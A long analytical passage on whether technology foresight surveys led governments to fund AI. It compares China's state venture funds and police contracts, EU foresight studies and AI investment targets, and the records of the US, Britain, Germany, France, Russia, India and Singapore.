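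AI made up 23 per cent of the state funds' investment and 21 per cent of private funds' investment. These shares were similar, but private investors may have been following the state. Among 4,115 AI firms that received both kinds of money, the government invested first in about 71 per cent of the cases examined. Private money was also more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think private investors read a direct investment as a sign that a firm fits upcoming policy, though they say political connections and corruption may also play a part.

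The state also chose different firms from private investors. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as the average state-backed one. By 2023 the state-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 per cent. The privately backed firms grew more slowly but still produced more in total. It is easier to grow quickly from a small base, and we can't tell from this comparison how the state-backed firms would have done without state money. The geographical difference is clearer. State funds were spread across poorer inland provinces, some of which had almost no private venture capital.

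The AI plan probably caused little of the growth in the state funds themselves. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, date the rapid increase from 2014 and attribute it to a reform of the law on government budgets. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, conclude that the plan directed an existing system of funds towards AI. That is plausible, but state funds' AI investment had been growing steadily since 2015, so some of the shift towards AI also came before the plan.

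The government has more power to steer investment now than in 2017, because other investors have left. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. In 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of new contributions to venture funds. Cao (2025) recounts in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the industry and finance ministries then oversaw the creation of a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for early-stage AI projects in January 2025, partly with money from the state's chip fund. A national venture fund of 100 billion yuan for AI and several other technologies followed less than a year later.

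Central officials still don't fully control where this money ends up. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* attributes the gap between central aims and local practice to the competing interests of private investors, local leaders and the central government. Wang notes, for example, that national funds may run for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results they can show before they move. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back if a company misses a target. By the time the capital reaches a start-up, its investors may expect a return within three to five years, so the money is poorly suited to long-term research.

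### Police contracts and facial recognition

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best evidence that the Chinese state changed what AI companies produced. Training facial recognition software requires huge numbers of images of faces, which Chinese police have. A company that analyses street video for the police may be able to use the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, to build products for shops.

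To test this, the researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and 28,023 police and other public security contracts involving them, signed between 2013 and 2019. They collected the firms' official software registrations and used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer.

Firms that win police contracts may simply be better firms, and any government contract brings money and reputation. The researchers therefore compared firms that won their first police contract in areas with many surveillance cameras per person ("data-rich") with firms that won theirs in areas with few ("data-scarce"). Both groups gained a government customer, but the first got much more video. The researchers measured how each firm's output changed after its contract, then compared the change between the two groups.

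Firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. They also produced more software for the government, so the police work didn't crowd out commercial work. The two groups had been developing similarly before their contracts, and the result held when the researchers checked for other explanations, such as better access to capital or local political connections.

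Counting products is a crude way to measure innovation, and the model that sorted the products identified the customer correctly only 72 per cent of the time in tests. Even so, the design is much stronger than comparing AI output before and after 2017.

The effect, however, came from police purchasing and was only loosely connected to the AI plan. The government had already bought facial recognition under 1,899 contracts by the end of 2014. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments bought more of it after unrest in their areas. Police departments facing protests had reasons to buy these systems that didn't depend on an expert panel's view of computer vision.

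### The pilot zones

In February 2019, the science ministry began naming cities as pilot zones for AI innovation and development, starting with Beijing. OwnYourAI, a company that summarises research for business customers, puts the number at 18. Because the cities joined at different times, economists have treated the zones as a natural experiment.

The usual method compares changes in the zones with changes elsewhere. In an invented example, companies in a new zone go from 10 patents each to 16, while similar companies in other cities go from 8 to 11. The gains are 6 and 3, so the estimated effect is 3 patents per company. The estimate is right only if both groups would have gained equally without the policy. That is doubtful here because the first two zones, Beijing and Shanghai, were leading AI centres that could well have pulled further ahead on their own.

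Many of these studies also measure outcomes only loosely related to AI. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* examines listed companies from 2011 to 2023 and a second set of zones with a similar name, meant for AI "innovation and application". It reports that the policy reduced filings of low-value environmental patents. This may be a real benefit, but it is very little evidence of whether the zones sped up AI.

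### Was the state riding a wave?

Triolo and Goodrich argued in 2018 that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. By one estimate they cite, Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups in 2017, against 38 per cent for American ones. The number of deals had begun to climb early that year, before the plan came out in July. Baidu promised to add $1.5 billion over three years to research on its self-driving programme, and Alibaba planned to invest $15 billion in a research academy focused heavily on AI. Public research funding of a few billion dollars a year was significant compared with these sums, but unlikely to dominate. Triolo and Goodrich also noted that earlier national drives for the internet of things and big data seemed to have faded.

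Seven years later, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in RAND's *Full Stack*. They attribute most of Chinese AI's growth to private technology companies. They think state support has made the industry more competitive and will probably speed up its progress further, despite waste such as poor allocation of AI chips among companies.

A good reply to the wave argument is that a government can matter without providing most of the money, for example by training people. WITA's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* credits the government with helping to expand university AI programmes across the country, which made China the second-largest home of AI talent. But many of the best researchers still preferred to work abroad, so China did not get the full benefit.

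Triolo and Goodrich expected Chinese AI to get a bigger boost from cities buying smart-city systems than from research grants, and the findings on police contracts suggest they were right that government purchasing mattered. The case that the plan had an effect is therefore stronger for the direction of Chinese AI than for its pace. There is no good estimate of how much slower Chinese AI would have been without the plan, and the size of the private investment suggests that the difference was modest in the early years.

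### Language models came from elsewhere

According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders in 2017 mostly thought of AI as a set of separate applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. The planning commission's 14 projects matched this view. By the early 2020s Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed the country had largely caught up with the United States.

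The state had backed the areas where China was already strong, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that American companies had moved ahead in a different one. It would be harsh to blame the CAE's experts alone. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only a month before the plan came out, and few people foresaw what it would lead to.

The state also backed AI laboratories. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supported by the city and the science ministry, built a very large language model called Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. Chan (2025) writes in *China's AI industrial policy* that state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab play a key part in basic research and in training people. But the rush into language models began with ChatGPT. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical,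 and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the result a significant waste of computing power.

The most successful newcomer was DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, relied on its money and was not part of the national team. When DeepSeek's R1 model reached the world frontier in January 2025, China's leaders seemed surprised, according to Singer and Sheehan, and only then began inviting leading AI developers to high-level party meetings. The best argument that the state contributed is again talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody who built its earlier V2 model had come back from overseas. Chinese universities trained those people, but the country had strong computing departments long before 2017, and it is hard to say how many such people the AI plan added.

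Humanoid robots are a better example of the government leading. In November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines that described them as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities followed with action plans and funds. Wang reports that Chinese start-ups building robots and other AI for the physical world raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, and that more than 150 manufacturers had entered the humanoid market. Unitree, founded in 2016, had raised only modest sums before the guidelines, but quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan after them, partly from state investors. Technical progress and excitement abroad must explain some of this boom, but local governments set up their funds soon after the ministry published its guidelines.

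This fits a wider preference for manufacturing. Cheng and colleagues find that state and private venture funds back broadly similar industries, but that state money is more concentrated in manufacturing. Chan likewise describes Chinese AI policy as especially focused on "hard tech" such as robots and industrial automation.

### The lists and plans of 2025 and 2026

The CAE's list of nearly 300 technologies came out on 31 July 2025. China Daily reports 163 in information engineering, 122 that apply AI to traditional industries and other sciences, and 12 AI "hotspots" close to daily life. They include multimodal large models, 6G and AI-assisted drug design. Yu Shaohua, a CAE member, said the list should give a "strategic reference for AI development plans". So many entries would make it hard to choose priorities from the list, and companies were already investing heavily in several of the technologies.

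Less than four weeks later, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The CAE's list can't have been its source, because Premier Li Qiang had announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024. Compared with the 2017 plan, the new policy puts more weight on using AI than on inventing it.

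In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for AI Plus to go ahead in full. That December, "Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049" made a much bolder forecast. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the first of its ten visions has AI passing the "technological singularity" and advancing towards superintelligence, with direct links between brains and machines. Others include household robots, flying cars and commercial fusion power. CGTN overlooked decades of Chinese foresight when it called the document the country's first comprehensive attempt to outline long-term technological prospects. The contributors came from a scientific forum, the Shanghai AI Lab, a state power company and the research arms of Huawei, Tencent and China Mobile. They reached their visions through discussion, and several of them work for organisations that sell the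 technologies they forecast.

The government released the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026, three months after the forecast. The party had already set the plan's course on AI before the forecast came out, so the forecast could have influenced the details at most.

Observers disagree about whether China's leaders share the forecast's focus on superintelligence. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to the US Congress the month after the plan's release, Chan (2026) said he thought policymakers wanted a powerful general-purpose technology for the whole economy. He said they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the party-state has come to see AGI as both attainable and necessary. It cites state spending on computing centres and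 research, and Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of what the government wants, and computing centres serve either aim. AI Plus's numerical targets are for the use of AI, which fits Chan's reading better.

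## What did foresight in Europe do for AI?

Foresight probably played only a small part in the EU's decision to fund AI. In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, drew up its most influential technology list, which did not include AI. When it proposed a large increase in AI investment in 2018, it justified the increase mainly by citing American and Asian spending. Its two large foresight studies of 2017 to 2019 covered AI, but one had too many priorities to favour AI and the other came out after the decision.

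### How a study becomes a European grant

The EU pays for research through multi-year framework programmes, which began around the same time as ESPRIT. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe, with a budget of about €95.5 billion, runs from 2021 to 2027. The Commission orders foresight studies while it prepares the next programme, then proposes a budget and broad subjects, which national governments and the European Parliament negotiate. Once the programme starts, officials write a strategic plan for the next few years, followed by more detailed work programmes with calls for proposals. Outside reviewers score the applications. Most large collaborative calls require applicants to have partners in at least three countries.

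Member states run their own foresight programmes and research budgets, and those budgets together are far larger than the EU's. Even if all EU policymakers followed an EU foresight study closely, it would affect only a small part of Europe's public research money.

### A list without AI

The European Commission's *Preparing for our future* (September 2009) proposed five "key enabling technologies", which many industries need to develop new products: nanotechnology, micro- and nanoelectronics, photonics (the science of using light), advanced materials and biotechnology. Later accounts usually list six because the Commission later added advanced manufacturing, which it had mentioned in 2009 only as important for the supply chain of the others.

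Neither version of the list included AI. The closest the Commission came was to cite "modern robotics" as an example of advanced manufacturing. It deliberately left out software because other EU initiatives already supported it, so AI's absence partly reflects how officials had divided up the work and is not a judgement that AI was unimportant.

The German think tank cep objected to the whole exercise at the time, arguing that choosing key technologies "assumes knowledge that politicians cannot possess". AI's absence somewhat supports that view, although the Japanese and Korean experts who wrote surveys in the next three years did no better.

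The list influenced funding. According to the European Commission's *Re-finding Industry* (2018), by an independent expert group, officials used the list to design the industrial technology part of Horizon 2020. Fifteen member states and 65 per cent of EU regions made at least one of the technologies a priority for their own development funds, and the European Investment Bank lent €11.8 billion for them between 2013 and 2016. AI had no heading of its own, but AI researchers could still apply for money under information technology, and the EU put €1.2 billion into partnerships with industry on robotics and big data for 2014–20.

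The same expert group proposed to change that in April 2018. Its chair, Jürgen Rüttgers, had been Germany's research minister in the 1990s. The group kept the six technologies but merged four of them into two, widened biotechnology to "life sciences", and added AI and "digital security and connectivity".

The group cited foresight studies from France, Germany, Finland, Russia and the OECD, but used them to argue that the existing six technologies were still important. It argued for the two new fields on the grounds that Europe was strong in them and that China, South Korea and the United States had made them strategic priorities. For China it cited the industrial plan Made in China 2025, although AI is not named among the ten industries it lists from that plan. The group also surveyed about 2,500 people in five countries. More than 95 per cent had heard of AI, but when asked what the EU should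 fund, respondents favoured nanotechnology and new materials, biotechnology, and security and connectivity.

"Artificial intelligence and robotics" became a heading in Horizon Europe. The expert group may have helped, but AI was already a priority for the Commission, which published its AI strategy the same month the group finished its report.

### BOHEMIA and the hundred breakthroughs

The Commission had also ordered a much larger foresight study, called BOHEMIA. *What is the BOHEMIA study?*, published by the Commission, describes it as the main foresight study behind the proposal for Horizon Europe. There is good evidence that officials used it. In a foreword to the final report, the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, writes that its early scenarios helped shape a high-level group's advice on the next programme. He adds that its survey data helped the Commission think about "missions",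 meaning research organised around a specific public goal.

For the study reported in *Transitions on the Horizon*, Weber, Andreescu and colleagues (2018) wrote 147 statements about the future and invited about 15,500 people to judge how likely and how significant each one was. About 1,500 registered, and roughly half of them completed at least one field. In this Delphi survey without separate rounds, respondents saw the group's answers online as they came in and could add arguments for their own. They could also go back and change their answers, but only about 18 per cent of those who completed a field did so.

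The researchers grouped the most likely statements into 19 scenarios for 2040 and asked the public what research each one called for. AI had no scenario of its own but featured most in "Ubiquitous Expert Systems", in which people routinely use simulations, data analysis and learning systems to manage complex situations. Although the name recalls the expert systems of the 1980s, respondents most wanted research on "better machine-learning algorithms". This was also one of 24 top research directions, alongside energy storage, sustainable farming and breeding human organs.

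The ratings gave officials little basis for choosing what to fund, because respondents scored most scenarios between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 for the need for EU investment. A scenario about protecting nature scored highest, and the only very low score, 3.25, went to one in which people share data about their emotions online. The survey also came late, in May and June 2017, more than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

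AI was much more prominent in the next study, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* (Warnke, Cuhls and colleagues, 2019), which adapted a method from a Finnish parliamentary study. The researchers used machine learning to search recent scientific and technical literature for emerging technologies, had experts narrow down the results, and added 13 social practices such as basic income. Their first recommendation was to "position Europe strategically for the forthcoming AI wave".

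This is the clearest endorsement of AI in EU foresight, but it was not very selective. The "wave" covered 16 of the 87 technologies, including chatbots, brain-like chips, flying cars and indoor farms. The study also came too late to have caused the EU's AI strategy. The researchers finished it in May 2019, more than a year after the Commission published the strategy.

Warnke and colleagues also compared Europe's strength in each technology, using expert opinion and the EU's share of patents and publications. They rated Europe as a leader in chatbots and as weak in computing memory. Three and a half years later, an American company released ChatGPT. Patents and publications show where research happens, but they were a poor guide to which companies would build the leading product. The warning about Europe's weakness in hardware was more useful.

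### Twenty billion euros a year

The EU made its main commitment on AI in December 2018, when the European Commission and the member states aimed, in the *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), to raise public and private investment in AI gradually to €20 billion a year over the next decade. To show that Europe was behind, the Commission cited figures from the consultancy McKinsey for private investment in 2016: €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

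About €7 billion of the annual target was to be public money, which the Commission described as "on par with other continents". The EU budget would supply at least €1 billion a year from 2021. The Commission therefore directly controlled about 5 per cent of the total target, and the rest depended on national governments and companies. Only five member states, including Britain, had an AI strategy at the time.

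The EU's part of the money did grow. The Commission had already raised AI funding under Horizon 2020 to €1.5 billion for 2018–20, or €500 million a year, so €1 billion a year was double that. Horizon Europe was only about a quarter larger than Horizon 2020. AI funding therefore grew much faster than EU research funding overall, though some of the increase came from Digital Europe, a separate programme that mainly helps organisations use new technology.

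It is much harder to tell whether Europe as a whole got near €20 billion. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, made the main estimates and defined investment broadly, including spending on skills, data, product design and company reorganisation. Its *AI Watch* first put the total for 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, then estimated €12.7–16 billion for 2020, after growth of 20 to 28 per cent that year. Those figures imply roughly €10–13 billion for 2019, well above the earlier estimate.

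In March 2022 the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch Index* reported that the EU was on track to pass the target if investment kept growing by 39 per cent a year. The centre later estimated that growth had already slowed in 2020. The European Commission now warns on its AI investment dashboard that the data has not been updated since 2020.

In a 2024 report, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that the Commission had generally managed to increase spending on AI research, but that its coordination with member states had only "limited effects". The Commission lacked the powers and information to do better. It had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed, and nobody had worked out how much each country would contribute to the EU's target.

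The auditors also found that EU research money had not significantly increased private co-financing, and that testing facilities and shared data platforms had been slow to start. The gap between total American and EU investment in AI had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

National governments accepted much of this criticism but not all of the remedies. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), ministers agreed that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for new ones. But they warned that binding national targets could lead countries to duplicate one another's research. They also resisted labelling AI spending in the EU budget because they did not want more paperwork for grant recipients. Without national targets or labelled spending, any new EU total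 will also be hard to check.

### Gigafactories and the next budget

In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, whose most expensive part was computing power. The EU and member states were already setting up "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. The Commission proposed adding up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as in the AI factories then under construction. Companies and governments would build and run them together.

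The Commission wants €20 billion for the gigafactories, as part of a €200 billion investment initiative called InvestAI. Most of the €200 billion is private investment that the Commission hopes to attract, so the total is a poor guide to how much public spending will change. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest in building gigafactories in 16 member states, but that doesn't commit them to pay. The economic argument for the plan came largely from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which attributed much of the EU's slow productivity growth to its weakness in digital technology.

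How much the EU itself can contribute depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, nearly twice the current amount before adjusting for inflation, and a separate competitiveness fund that would also support digital technology. National governments must agree the overall budget unanimously, and the Parliament must consent. EU leaders gave themselves until the end of 2026 to reach a deal.

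Foresight may have had more influence on a smaller project, called RAISE. In July 2023 the Commission asked its scientific advisers how European researchers could make better use of AI. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) reports on the foresight workshop that followed, attended by 27 scientists and other experts. The advisers then recommended a European institute for AI in science, spread over several sites. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot along similar lines, with €107 million. This time the advice came before the funding, although the Commission had asked for it eight months after ChatGPT's release.

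### Britain, Germany and France

Britain had been running national foresight since 1994. In January 2013 its science minister, David Willetts, published a pamphlet on "eight great technologies", drawing partly on work by the Government Office for Science. The eight were big data, satellites, robotics and autonomous systems, synthetic biology, regenerative medicine, agricultural science, advanced materials and energy storage. AI was not on the list, just as it was missing from the Chinese megaproject list three years later, but big data and robotics were close to it. The Treasury had announced £600 million for the eight technologies in December 2012, including £189 million for big data and energy-efficient computing and £35 million for robotics. AI got its own programme only after a separate review in 2017 by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, which led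 to a package of almost £1 billion in public and private money in 2018. In January 2025 a government plan promised to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. Britain has also become a leading funder of research on the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

Germany's research ministry replaced its Delphi surveys of the 1990s with broader "foresight cycles". The first, from 2007 to 2009, recommended cooperation between people and technology as a new field, and the ministry set up a unit for it. This is a rare case of foresight changing how a ministry organised its work. It affected the direction of research more than its pace, because the unit dealt with how people use machines rather than how to make them more capable. Germany's main AI institute, DFKI, dates from 1988, before any of these exercises. The national AI strategy of November 2018 promised €3 billion by 2025,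 later raised to €5 billion. Two months before the strategy came out, the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (2018) invited experts from companies and research institutes to recommend what it should contain on AI in manufacturing. As with the CAE in China, the experts advised on the content of a strategy the government had already decided to write.

France has published lists of key technologies about every five years since 1995. The 2016 edition, which looked ahead to 2020, included AI two years before the EU's expert group proposed it. But AI was one of 47 technologies, so the list gave ministers little reason to single it out. France's large commitment to AI followed a report that the prime minister had requested from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. In March 2018 Villani recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence,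 creating a network of AI institutes, and paying young researchers much better. President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion over five years the day after the report came out, so he must have settled on the amount beforehand.

### Why Europe has few leading AI companies

Governments may have chosen AI too late, or along with too many other things, and the EU's record fits this description. Late priorities may have deprived European AI of some years of public funding, but they don't explain why the same problem affected technologies that had priority. Nanotechnology was one of the EU's five in 2009, and the Commission reported at the time that total research spending on it in the EU was similar to that in the United States. European companies were still worse at turning the research into products. The United States built the leading AI companies without a regular national foresight survey.

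A shortage of capital explains more. In 2009 the European Commission noted that American venture capitalists had invested about three times as much as their European counterparts in high-tech companies in 2005, and that investors in the United States supplied over 80 per cent of the world's venture capital for nanotechnology. It also complained that every member state had its own regulations, standards and purchasing rules, which made it hard for a company to grow across Europe. The auditors described similar problems 15 years later. *The futures of artificial intelligence*, a foresight report on European research, lists fragmented markets and investment gaps among the reasons European organisations have adopted AI unevenly. Officials had long known about this problem. Rüttgers wrote in 2018 that the EU lacked implementation, not awareness, and more foresight studies would mainly have added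 to the awareness.

DeepMind is the best-known example. Its founders started it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, so Europe had the researchers and an early lead, but an American company had the money to keep expanding DeepMind. The French company Mistral has stayed independent since 2023, partly with money from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. People also leave Europe, and according to the Commission's 2018 plan, 240,000 Europeans were in Silicon Valley in 2017, though most were probably not AI specialists.

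Computing power is a more recent constraint. European governments built large public supercomputers, but mainly for scientific work such as climate modelling, and no European company has a cloud business on the scale of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This constraint matters a great deal for companies training large language models, but it is hard to separate from the shortage of capital, because a well-funded start-up can rent computing from an American provider. Gigafactories could relieve the shortage of chips, but European companies might still lack the customers and investors they need to use them.

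Regulation is the most disputed explanation for Europe's gap with North America in private AI investment, but the EU's main data protection law and its AI Act came too late to have created it. The first applied only from May 2018 and the second entered into force in 2024, while North America's private investment in AI was already about five times Europe's in 2016. Older national privacy laws may have had some effect before then. The EU laws could still have made Europe's position worse, since strict privacy rules can make it harder to collect training data, companies complain about the cost of complying with the AI Act, and the gap did widen after 2018.

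## Would AI have been funded anyway?

Most governments would probably have funded AI without foresight programmes. The United States built the world's largest AI industry without a regular national foresight survey, while Russia ran an elaborate one and has a small AI sector. Evaluations have found that foresight programmes changed who worked together and how officials divided some research money, but they have not found that the programmes produced large new budgets.

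### What the United States had instead

American foresight is scattered across the government because most research money comes from separate agencies with their own aims and many politicians distrust central planning, according to *Impact of technology foresight*, a review of national programmes (Cassingena Harper, 2013). The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, ran several surveys in the 1980s and 1990s, but they had little effect on policy.

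DARPA's way of choosing research is almost the opposite of a Delphi survey. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time, and a manager who convinces the agency's leaders can start a programme without a consensus among experts. DARPA kept funding AI this way after Strategic Computing ended in 1993. A programme it began in 2003 to build a software assistant led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert, and no entrant got further than about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished the next year's course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team, later started Google's driverless car project.

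DARPA invited proposals for deep learning research in April 2009, three years before an image-recognition contest made the method famous and a year before Japan published a survey in which no topic mentioned AI by name. A few officials could back an unfashionable method that a large panel might have left out. DARPA also backs many ideas that fail, so this doesn't prove that its managers are better forecasters. But an unpopular field has a better chance of being funded when several funders choose independently.

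The United States has also had official technology lists. In 1990 the Commerce Department included AI among 12 emerging technologies. The same year Congress ordered a regular report on critical technologies. The first report, in 1991, listed 22, including software and high-performance computing, but AI had no entry of its own. DARPA could fund AI whether or not AI was on either list.

Technology lists became popular again around 2020. In October of that year, the White House named 20 technologies, including AI, as essential to national security and promised to support the companies developing them, according to GovWin IQ's *Private Sector’s Role in National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). A subcommittee of officials produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022), coordinating with the National Security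 Council to identify priorities. The officials did not have to spend anything on the technologies they listed. Agencies "may consult" the list when they plan research, recruit foreign talent or protect sensitive technology, according to *What are Critical and Emerging Technologies?*

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 came closer to a national system for setting priorities. The law requires a national technology strategy. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a group of researchers who study how to set such priorities, calls this unprecedented. The law also requires the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of American university research outside medicine, to keep a list of at most ten key technology areas and five national challenges. The NSF must review the list every year and assess how the technologies relate to the challenges.

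Congress wrote the first version of the list itself and put AI at the top, three months before ChatGPT came out. Members of Congress had proposed a similar list in 2020, so this wasn't a reaction to chatbots. But it wasn't early either, since the Obama administration had published its AI reports in 2016. Nor did making something a priority guarantee its funding. The act authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress then provided only about $9.1 billion.

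The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 measures, many of them about regulation, data centres, energy and exports. Officials invited public comments and received more than 10,000, but did not ask experts to rank AI against other technologies. In November 2025 the president launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. An executive order can direct a department's existing resources, but only Congress can provide new money. The administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's fiscal 2026 budget by more than half while protecting AI funding within it, but Congress refused most of the cut.

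All of these documents could have been written without a foresight survey. There were also many existing technology lists to copy. *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, from the American policy group SCSP, examined 78 lists in 2022 and later found 112 more that governments and other organisations in the United States, China and allied countries had published or updated since.

### Russia, India and Singapore

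Russia's foresight looked much more like Japan's. The education and science ministry sponsored a large Delphi survey in the late 2000s and then a national foresight study to 2030, coordinated by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. More than 2,000 experts took part, and the prime minister approved the results in January 2014. One of the study's seven priority fields was information and communication technology as a whole. AI became a national priority only in October 2019, when President Vladimir Putin approved a strategy that the state-controlled bank Sberbank had helped to write.

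Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have built useful Russian-language models, but neither is among the world's leading AI developers. The war in Ukraine explains part of this. Sanctions since 2022 have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips and foreign capital, many programmers have left, and Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024. The present state of Russian AI is therefore an unfair measure of the foresight study. But more than five years passed between the study's approval and Russia's first AI strategy, and in that time Russia achieved little in AI by the standards of the United States or China.

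India has held large foresight exercises only occasionally. A government council published *Technology Vision 2020* in 1996 and another report, looking ahead to 2035, in January 2016. In his 2018 budget speech, the finance minister asked NITI Aayog, a government think tank, to lead a national AI programme, and it published a strategy that June. The large commitment came in March 2024, when the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, with the largest share for computing power. By then, 16 months after ChatGPT's release, many other governments also wanted domestic language models.

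Singapore's officials have used scenarios since the 1990s, and a unit in the prime minister's office has specialised in long-term futures since 2009. The scenarios help ministries prepare for different situations but don't rank technologies. Even so, the government started a national AI programme in May 2017 with S$150 million over five years, a few months before Britain made AI a formal priority. In 2024 it promised more than S$1 billion over the next five years. Singapore acted quickly without a ranking, probably because it is small, rich and used to planning around foreign technology companies.

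### When did AI become a priority?

If foresight surveys had caused governments to fund AI, we would expect countries with surveys to have started funding it earlier than countries without them. The table lists each country's first national strategy, plan or programme specifically for AI since deep learning's success in 2012.

| Country | Regular national technology foresight | First AI priority since 2012 | Form |
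|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | yes | May 2015 | state AI research centre |
| South Korea | yes | March 2016 | funding programme |
| China | yes | May 2016 | three-year plan |
| United States | no | October 2016 | research strategy |
| Canada | no | March 2017 | funded national strategy |
| Singapore | no, uses scenarios | May 2017 | funding programme |
| Britain | yes | November 2017 | part of industrial strategy |
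| France | yes | March 2018 | funded national strategy |
| India | occasional | June 2018 | national strategy |
| Germany | yes | November 2018 | funded national strategy |
| Russia | yes | October 2019 | national strategy |

All 11 governments acted after 2012 and before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Ten acted after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, most of them within three years. The median date was November 2017 for the seven countries with regular foresight and March 2017 for the three without it. Judging by these dates, regular foresight did not make governments act sooner.

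Foresight surveys are unlikely to explain why the first three countries started early. All three had surveys, which is the best evidence for foresight in the table, but those by NISTEP, KISTEP and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had given AI little prominence by then. The three countries may have moved early because they had large electronics or internet companies and governments used to directing industry. Such governments are also more likely to run national surveys.

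The timing also makes AlphaGo's effect look larger than it was. Officials had probably prepared the South Korean programme before the match, and the Chinese plan came out only two months after it. China had already included AI as one of 11 areas in a July 2015 policy for the internet economy. AlphaGo may have brought forward decisions that deep learning and investment by companies such as Google had made likely.

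All of these governments had AI on their agendas before ChatGPT was released, but its release helps explain the size of their later budgets. India's computing programme, Singapore's billion dollars of funding and Japan's support for language models all came after it.

This comparison is good evidence that a government doesn't need a survey to make AI a priority, and Russia's record shows that a government with a survey may still act late. It is much weaker evidence about anything else. It covers only 11 countries, which are not independent cases because they watched one another. The dates also depend on what counts as a priority: if DARPA's steady funding counted, the United States would come first by decades. A survey might also have influenced how much a government spent, or on which kind of AI, without changing when it started.

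### What evaluators found

Evaluations of individual programmes can detect these smaller effects. Britain's first Technology Foresight programme is a useful case because it was partly meant to redirect public research money. It began in 1994 with 15 panels. They consulted thousands of people, partly through a compulsory Delphi survey, and made more than 360 recommendations. The government then encouraged research councils and ministries to follow the results.

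The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review for members of parliament, compared official claims with what happened next. The government office in charge pointed to the large share of research council budgets that matched foresight priorities. The reviewers thought this match "would probably have happened anyway", and that foresight had made only a marginal difference. They were more impressed by new contacts between universities and companies. The panels made little use of the Delphi results.

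The programme brought some funding of its own. Running it cost the office more than £6 million, and ministers set aside £40 million over three years for joint research on foresight priorities. More than 500 groups applied in the first round, but there was money for only 24. Some observers contrasted the small sums for following up the results with much larger cuts to the trade ministry's technology budget. The programme could also harm a field the panels had overlooked. Nanotechnology was missing from the priority lists, and the reviewers found that this appeared to be a fatal handicap when researchers competed for support.

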